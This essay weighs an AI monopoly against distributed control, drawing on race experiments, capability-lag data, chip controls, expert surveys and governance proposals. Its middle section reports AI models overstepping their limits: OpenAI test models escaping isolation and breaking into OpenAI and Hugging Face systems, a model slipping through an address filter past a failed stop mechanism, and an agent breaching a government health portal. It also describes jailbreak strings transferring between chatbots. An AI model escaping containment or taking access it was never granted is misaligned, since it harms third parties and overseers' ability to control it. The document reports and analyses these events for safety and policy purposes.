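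They did not test a lone developer, but their payoff rule implies that, in a race of average length at the lowest risk setting, a lone player would expect 127 points from always choosing Safe and about 122 from always choosing Unsafe. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a lone developer has no reason to hurry. A one-player version would therefore mainly test whether players understood the rules. To learn about monopoly, experimenters would also have to let the winner exploit or exclude everyone else.

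### From a few dollars to a civilisation

The leaders in the first Swiss experiment earned between about $12 and $21 for 15 minutes' work. Nobody knows how their behaviour would change if the prize were control of the world. A larger prize is more tempting, but the much greater harm might make some people more careful. The experimenters chose leaders at random, whereas people who reach the top of a government or an AI company have usually competed for power. They also tend to act through organisations, whose members may restrain or encourage them.

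Laboratory rules also protect players. Even the most selfish king in these games cannot rewrite the payoff rule, punish critics or refuse to let the experiment end, whereas an actor with a monopoly on advanced AI might do all three. The record of rulers whom nobody could remove is better evidence of how such an actor would behave than any of these games.

Experimenters also choose the chance of disaster. Milinski's 90% and the odds on the facilitators' dice are assumptions, so researchers cannot use these games to estimate the yearly hazard under either distributed or concentrated control. At most, the results can suggest whether a change, such as adding a rival or letting players talk, makes people more or less careful.

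The gap is different for language models, because a government could use one to advise its leaders or run its defences. But instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. In the race experiment, the share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when models were told that the head of their company liked taking risks than when they were told that the head avoided them. A model that was cautious in a published test could therefore be reckless for an owner who wrote different instructions.

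## What the AI industry shows about monopoly, spread and shared failure

In December 2026 nobody had a monopoly on advanced AI. Several American companies had models close to the highest level of capability, and Chinese companies were giving away models that were a few months behind. The industry is still useful evidence, because its companies have gained and lost leads, held back a dangerous model and had accidents. But none of the models they have released could dominate the world, so any conclusion about an AI monopoly is an inference from much weaker systems.

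### How large the leads are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into one score. The table gives these scores for leading models released between February and April 2026.

| Developer | Model | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 | 156–167 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | 154–165 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 | 153–164 |
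| Meta | Muse Spark | 155 | 151–164 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 152 | 148–159 |

The ranges overlap too much for the index to show which American company was ahead. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by October Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February.

Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. People can use closed models only through a service the developer controls. How far open-weight models are behind closed ones depends on the test.

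| Test | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI's index) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability (Artificial Analysis's index) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

Raschka (2026) calculated the 93-day gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by looking up when a closed model had first matched the current score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The hacking figure, from Lee and Barry (2026) in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the furniture test are both Epoch AI's.

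Some of these estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, across 17 benchmarks in total. Developers can train their models on material that resembles a public test, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what is happening inside these labs. A company's actual lead could be much longer than its public models suggest.

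### Whether a leader could keep others out

Open-weight models make it difficult for a leader to stop others from catching up, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's account, the companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and they like the models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would reduce American dependence on them but would not stop anyone else from using them.

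Control of chips can slow the development of new models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used these data centres to access Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

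Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot always released models two months behind, it would fall up to eight months behind between six-monthly releases and up to fourteen between yearly ones. That delay is substantial, but the rule doesn't stop Google or OpenAI from catching up with Anthropic. To create a national monopoly, the US government would also have to take control of American AI companies.

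Better algorithms weaken chip controls over time. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He reveals that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need chips to test new ideas.

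In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored 147 after an estimated 5 × 10^26 training operations. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 after about 6 × 10^24, roughly an eightieth as many. Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative, and developers can use less computing power without inventing anything if they train on a stronger model's answers. Even a tenfold reduction would be large for half a year.

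*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would reach the leader's current capability in about 15 months. It might take longer, because fewer chips would also slow the rival's search for better algorithms.

A leader could try to keep its algorithms secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its competitors do not. The publicly visible gaps between developers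 suggest that such secrets have so far given a lead of months rather than years.

This could change if AI took over AI research. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes for OpenAI that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening, although agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. If a company three months ahead automated its research and began to advance ten times as fast, it would make 30 months of progress at the old speed before a rival reached the same stage three months later. Its lead would still be three months by the calendar, but the gap in capability would be ten times as large. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, that might be enough for a successful attack if the leader could prepare one within three months. Nobody has observed an acceleration of this size, and the leader might run short of chips or of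 time for experiments long before making that much progress.

### What happened when Anthropic held back a model

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

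Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. If it was not, early access helped the selected organisations less than Anthropic's announcement implied, because defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it. Keeping the model from attackers could still have been worthwhile, because many known flaws stay unfixed for months.

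On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, available to everyone. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so customers could use most of its abilities while Anthropic tried to withhold the dangerous ones. This is a different kind of restriction, and it works only while the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights.

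Other developers were not far behind. On 1 September, about five months after Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI applied its own threshold and did not claim the two models were equal. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, a model similar to Mythos Preview could be free to download by late 2026, though it could take longer if Mythos was as far ahead of the trend as Epoch AI thought.

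OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". Its value depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. If they repaired a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, 64% would be left after two months and 21% after seven. A monopolist could keep the window open much longer than a company with rivals, which is a real argument for concentration. But the monopolist would also decide whose software to protect, and could leave its opponents' systems unrepaired.

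Epoch AI's review measured what the model could do, so we can't infer from it how many attacks the restriction prevented. The episode does show that a company can keep a powerful model from the public for two months. A similar delay may not help against an engineered disease, because developing vaccines and cleaning the air in buildings can take years.

### Accidents inside the leading companies

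Limiting customers' access does not protect anyone from the developer's own experiments. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested models for hacking ability with some of their safeguards removed. The models got past the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Without being told to, they also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

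OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every use of models with tools. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

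On 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet address filter, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the mechanism for stopping it failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune. In one, an agent had breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September.

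OpenAI also gave up a product, confirming on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later. By then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training had no live internet access and a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

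One reading is that competition caused the haste. Every week of extra testing gives rivals time to catch up, and caution can be expensive, as it was with OpenAI's monitoring bill. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to check first that this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The race models describe this pressure. On this reading, a monopolist would have tested its containment properly before letting a model try to break out.

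However, OpenAI stopped work twice and shelved a model while its competitors kept going, so competition did not prevent it from acting once it knew about the problem. A company with no rivals could plausibly have made some of the same mistakes, such as misjudging which experiments were dangerous and trusting an emergency stop that did not work. Sagan found similar lapses in American nuclear forces, which did not compete for customers.

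The other reading is that outsiders exposed the faults. Hugging Face was an independent victim that could inspect its own systems, and METR investigated the agents' behaviour. The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. If one company owned every important AI service, there would be fewer outsiders to notice a break-in, and the company might find it easier to keep one quiet.

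But outsiders see only part of what happens. OpenAI disclosed many of the incidents itself, and nobody knows how much other companies have left undisclosed. Competition has also limited scrutiny, since Anthropic withheld METR's evidence to keep it from other developers. A monopolist couldn't use that excuse, but it would also face less pressure to be open, because there would be no competitor that might embarrass it by disclosing more.

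Both readings are plausible, and they support different remedies. Having fewer competitors could help if haste is the main problem, but if secrecy is, a developer needs inspectors with more power than METR had. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those leaders. Everyone who decides therefore belongs to the company. Lehane acknowledges that leading developers largely set their own rules.

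The 19 published cases cannot be used to estimate a yearly risk of catastrophe because they vary widely in seriousness, none came close to killing large numbers of people, and there is no count of how many times agents ran without trouble. They are strong evidence that leading developers can briefly lose control of agents, but they do not show on their own that the same developers would permanently lose control of a much stronger system. Such a system would be harder to contain, but it could also be better at finding gaps in its own containment before anyone ran a dangerous test.

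### Different companies, similar faults

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed tests in which their models had reached real organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further lapses from Anthropic's own August report, including a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Three separately owned companies made similar mistakes within a short time. They hire from the same small group of researchers and use similar methods, so their safety failures are unlikely to be independent.

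Customers also depend on a few suppliers. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic had 40% of business use in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. A fault at Anthropic alone could therefore have affected about two-fifths of this market. Open-weight models may since have reduced the concentration. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a single host of such models, was processing twice as much text in August as OpenAI's programming interface had in late March. This does not give a new market share, because the figures are from different dates and cheap models may process a lot of text for little money.

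Buying from several companies helps less if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

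Some of this agreement may be harmless. A question can have one especially tempting wrong answer, and if the official answer is mistaken, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the right one. Still, the result matters for any plan to have models check one another. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A monopolist that trained ten models to supervise each other would have this problem, and so would ten companies that relied on each other's models.

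Deliberate attacks can also carry over from one company's models to another's. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. The strings worked more than 80% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers could not inspect, but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Both models are long obsolete, but the difference between them suggests that having several developers gives some protection against a shared weakness, though how much depends on whether their training really differs.

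These studies measure wrong answers and broken rules, not whether several advanced systems would turn against people at the same time. Models might agree on exam questions because they were trained on the same texts, yet acquire different goals in later training. They might also differ on exams but share a flaw in how developers reward them. The findings are a reason not to treat different developers' failures as independent, but they do not show how much of the risk has a common cause.

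### The CrowdStrike outage

In one case involving ordinary software, people could measure the damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its customers' Windows computers. The update required 21 pieces of information, but the program that read it supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and the computer crashed.

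CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the update had disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. They included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. Parametrix, which analyses such losses for insurers, estimated the direct cost to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Many computers could not restart normally, so staff had to repair them one by one. CrowdStrike said more than 97% of the affected systems were back online after six days.

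CrowdStrike's software ran on only a small share of Windows computers, but its customers included many organisations that other people depended on, so market share alone would have greatly understated the danger. Computers with other security products still kept working, as did Apple and Linux machines running CrowdStrike's software. If every Windows computer had received the update, more than a hundred times as many would have been at risk, including those needed for the repairs.

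The company had sent this kind of update to all customers at once, partly to protect them quickly against new attacks. Afterwards it began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first. A monopolist could do the same, and could keep an older version of its AI running as a reserve. These measures can offer some protection against a shared fault without independent suppliers, if whoever controls the system accepts slower updates.

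Companies that offer AI as a service can likewise change a model for all their customers in one step, but a customer who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps that version until they choose to replace it. Downloaded copies make a monopoly hard to enforce, but they could also keep some services running when a central supplier fails.

The comparison with far stronger AI is weakest when it comes to recovery. CrowdStrike's update didn't prevent people from removing it, and technicians understood within hours what to delete. If a faulty AI system also ran the repair tools, or acted to stay switched on, a mistake that affected 1% of computers might be much harder to reverse.

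## Expert surveys and policy proposals between monopoly and open competition

Accidents with current AI do not show how dangerous much stronger systems would be, so estimates of that danger still depend on expert judgement. The main surveys show how much experts worry about rivalry and about concentrated power, and which of the two they think ordinary policy could reduce. None included a question on whether concentrating control of AI would lower the total risk.

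### How experts rank the dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts were given a list of 24 risks and rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. They did this twice, first assuming that the world carries on as it is, and then assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

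| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth of the 24 risks, but the top four scores are nearly equal. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

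The last two columns are more informative about monopoly. The experts expected pragmatic efforts to cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. If they are right, a monopoly would replace a problem that such efforts handle fairly well with one that they handle less well. The difference is suggestive at best, because different experts rated different risks, each imagined their own package of policies, and the uncertainty ranges are wide (12% to 25% for power centralisation under business as usual).

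The 18% figure is also not an estimate of q, the chance of a permanently bad regime. The category includes unequal wealth as well as political power, and a large enough financial loss counts as a catastrophe. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which policies would work.

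The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. For the version that asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The gap between them implies that a minority gave very high figures.

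That survey also covered the two dangers a monopoly would trade off against each other. About 73% of researchers thought that dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people.

These answers may be out of date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' median date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues separately surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) and found a different emphasis. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers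 concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team reports that researchers' worries were mostly more immediate and social than extinction.

Interviews address the question of who should control AI slightly more directly. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most frequent concerns were concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view. Some also explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

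### What the forecasts imply for a monopoly

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts surveyed in May and June estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They gave estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

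| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A risk of 10% by 2100 is far too low to justify the monopoly in the earlier illustrative case, which had a residual hazard of 0.1% a year. The monopoly would have the better chance of a good outcome over that period only if the risk under distributed control were above about 33%.

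A longer time horizon makes little difference. The rapid-progress figures imply a hazard of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. From 2050 the monopoly would therefore be hardly any safer than distributed control, and could never make up for its one-off losses. This conclusion would reverse if a monopolist could reduce the residual hazard far below 0.1% a year, but the experts did not estimate that. Their forecasts also describe the future they expect, which may already include some regulation or concentration.

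The same survey bears on whether a democracy could safely hold a monopoly. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Together these imply an average risk of at least 7% per country, or about 0.5% a year. In the earlier example with a distributed hazard of 0.2% and no time limit, a monopoly was worthwhile only if its yearly chance of turning into a permanent tyranny was below 0.08%. Most authoritarian governments are neither permanent nor worthless, so the yearly risk of permanent tyranny is lower than 0.5%, but it would have to be at least six times lower for a monopoly to be worthwhile.

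### One Western project or several

The fullest published comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. It examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their AGI projects into one. This is a smaller step than world monopoly, because China would still have its own project.

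A merger would end competition between Western companies, though Hadshar and Davidson think the gain might be modest. Teams inside one project can race each other, and a government can regulate several companies without merging them. Competitors also have reasons to expose each other's failings and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal model weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A project that politicians had set up to beat China would also be hard to pause before superintelligence.

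The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would attract more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings for spies to target than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the means and the strongest motive to steal them.

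They are most worried about power. A single project would make secret loyalties harder to detect and would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the president, because a government can supervise one project in more detail than five. Rules could require the project to sell access and submit to outside checks. However, a very powerful project could abandon those rules, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its products.

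Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but they stress how unsure they are. They say they might be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China could not speed up much. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher could accept their reasoning and still favour a merger.

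The strongest objection is that each extra project might mistake a dangerous system for a safe one. Hadshar and Davidson treat the number of projects mainly as a cause of racing, but this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, exists even without a race.

China's response limits how far this objection applies. Suppose four Western projects and one Chinese project each carry the same small, independent risk. Merging the four Western projects would leave two projects and cut the combined risk by about 60%. That gain would disappear if sharper rivalry made each remaining project two and a half times as risky.

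To reduce the number of gambles without a merger, the note also suggests requiring companies to get approval from a central body before they train significantly more capable AI. Several companies would still own advanced models, but none could take the most dangerous step on its own judgement.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who think the debate is pointless because AGI development will end up in one project anyway. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. To stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, they would also require it to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) used for its best one, but every sale would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

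### A coalition that might become a world government

MacAskill's *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) describes how the first AGI project might come to govern the world without anyone having planned it, if AI improves quickly enough. The project's board would probably have the final say over what its AI systems obey. If those systems soon led to superintelligence, the project could disarm other countries and prevent them from building their own, and the board would decide what happened next. A private company is the least likely kind of project to get this far, because its own government could take it over first.

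MacAskill argues that this scenario makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project, under an interim agreement that they must renegotiate after a set number of years. People would design permanent institutions later, with more time to think and with help from advanced AI. He holds these views weakly and has not argued that such a coalition is the best option overall.

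He thinks several governments are safer than one because the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. He would leave out authoritarian states, partly because the United States is unlikely to surrender power to a global democracy. He also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

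His most questionable argument is that, for moral diversity, moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people matters much more than going on to include all eight billion. The first step multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, and the second by only about eighty. But the second step would give a voice to nearly eight billion more people, who would have little reason to care that their exclusion looks small on a logarithmic scale.

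He does propose that outsiders receive major benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the weights, skimp on safety to catch up, or attack.

Votes inside the coalition would be fixed and weighted. If each person had a vote, a country could seize control by creating millions of digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States.

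Weighting votes could undo much of the protection that a coalition provides. If five members have equal votes, and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian during the interim period, the chance that authoritarian governments end up with a majority is below 1%. If one member instead has 60% of the votes, the chance is 10%, the same as if that country ran the project alone. Votes also matter only if the country that hosts the data centres respects them.

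### Sharing ownership

MacAskill's precedent for an interim agreement is Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 with an American company, Comsat, holding about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote share at 40%. The United States therefore gave up its majority by negotiation, whereas under the Baruch Plan it would have kept its atomic bombs until every other country had submitted to controls.

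An AI consortium on this model would lower the hazard by replacing its members' separate projects with a shared one, and the other members' votes would limit abuse. But the United States had a practical reason to share Intelsat, because an international telephone call needs a ground station at the other end. In AI, its allies' best source of similar leverage is the chip supply chain, since the most advanced chips depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. That leverage would shrink if the United States learned to make such chips without them.

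Nick Bostrom proposed a looser arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would keep building AGI under government regulation, but people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Foreigners who expected to share the profits would have less reason to sabotage the leader or race against it. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, this would count as lower enmity between teams, which can reduce the risk as much as having fewer teams. Bostrom's arrangement would also need far less diplomacy than a consortium.

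However, shareholders can receive profits without having control over the company. Small shareholders rarely restrain a determined chief executive, and rich countries would own most of the shares. The host government could also overrule the owners. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June 2026. Foreign investors in such a company could therefore be barred from using systems they partly own.

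### One builder under outside control

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter design, a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body permitted to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. If the ban held, it would remove almost all of the hazard from independent builders, and the consortium could spend as long as it liked on safety.

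A consortium would still have most of the drawbacks of a monopoly. Members could outvote a government that tried to misuse the AI, but there would be no independent rival system to contain a flaw in the consortium's own. The ban would also need inspectors everywhere and some way to deal with a nuclear power that refused to join, the problem that defeated international control of nuclear weapons.

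Hadshar and Davidson instead suggest dividing the work between a central project and several private companies. The central project would only train the most advanced models and test their safety. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with the companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Dangerous training would happen in one place, but customers could still choose between suppliers, and the companies would have the expertise to notice if something was wrong with the models.

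Under this division, all the companies would still start from the same models, so a hidden loyalty or a flaw in the original training could reach every customer at once. The central project would also keep its newest model to itself for a while, and even a short delay could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

### Stopping for a while

Under a verified moratorium, nobody builds AI beyond an agreed limit, and inspectors check that everyone complies. No country or company gains the power that a monopolist would have. A moratorium would remove the danger from new AI systems but not from existing ones, and its lasting value would depend on what people learned about safety during the pause. In the moratorium model, equal states can sustain a mutual pause if they fear catastrophe enough.

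*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because the world lacks the technical and political tools to control the pace of progress, they asked the US government to support an international effort to make a pause possible, but they did not call for a pause itself.

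Deciding what to inspect is part of the difficulty. The obvious choice is to limit training computation, but a limit of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. If algorithms kept becoming six times more efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 within three years to keep the same capability out of reach. A ban on research into better algorithms would slow these efficiency gains but would be much harder to enforce.

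Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's objection to a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". This is a good argument against the US pausing alone, but not against a pause that both countries can verify.

### Making attacks fail

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would leave control distributed and make the world harder to damage. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that, without putting anyone in charge, people should speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software with mathematically provable security. Defences that stopped half of all attacks and accidents would cut the combined hazard by about half, as would halving the number of controllers.

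The plan gives nobody a monopoly to abuse, and its defences are useful even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. But it fails against an attack for which no defence exists, and it offers little protection from a superintelligent system that escapes human control.

Buterin seems to accept this. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he added an emergency measure that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. Any one of the three bodies could still halt every chip, by mistake or as a threat.

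| Design | Who builds the most advanced AI | How it lowers the hazard | What limits abuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat-style consortium | Member states jointly, and any outsiders | Fewer separate projects | Weighted votes and renegotiation | The largest member or the host may dominate |
| Open global investment | Private companies | Less reason to race or attack | Shareholders and regulators | Owning shares gives little control |
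| Joint project with a ban elsewhere | One international body | Removes independent builders | Member states' votes | No backup, and outsiders may resist |
| Shared training, competing sellers | One central project | Dangerous training happens in one place | Sellers have nearly equal models | Every seller inherits the same flaws |
| Verified moratorium | Nobody, for a time | No new dangerous models | Nobody gains a decisive lead | Hard to verify, and must end somehow |
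| Defence-first decentralisation | Many companies and states | Attacks and accidents do less damage | Power stays spread out | Fails if attackers keep the advantage |

The designs can be combined. A moratorium could allow time to set up a consortium, and better defences would help under any of the designs. A government unsure how large the yearly hazard is can also develop defences and verification methods now and still choose later between distributed and concentrated control.

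### The agreements of 2026

Governments and companies made several promises about AI in late 2026, but none comes close to these designs. On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could find faults that a company had missed or hidden, but the accord does not limit what the companies build or give other countries any say in it.

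Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Because the United States and China did not sign, the agreement could not support a moratorium or a ban even if its terms were stricter.

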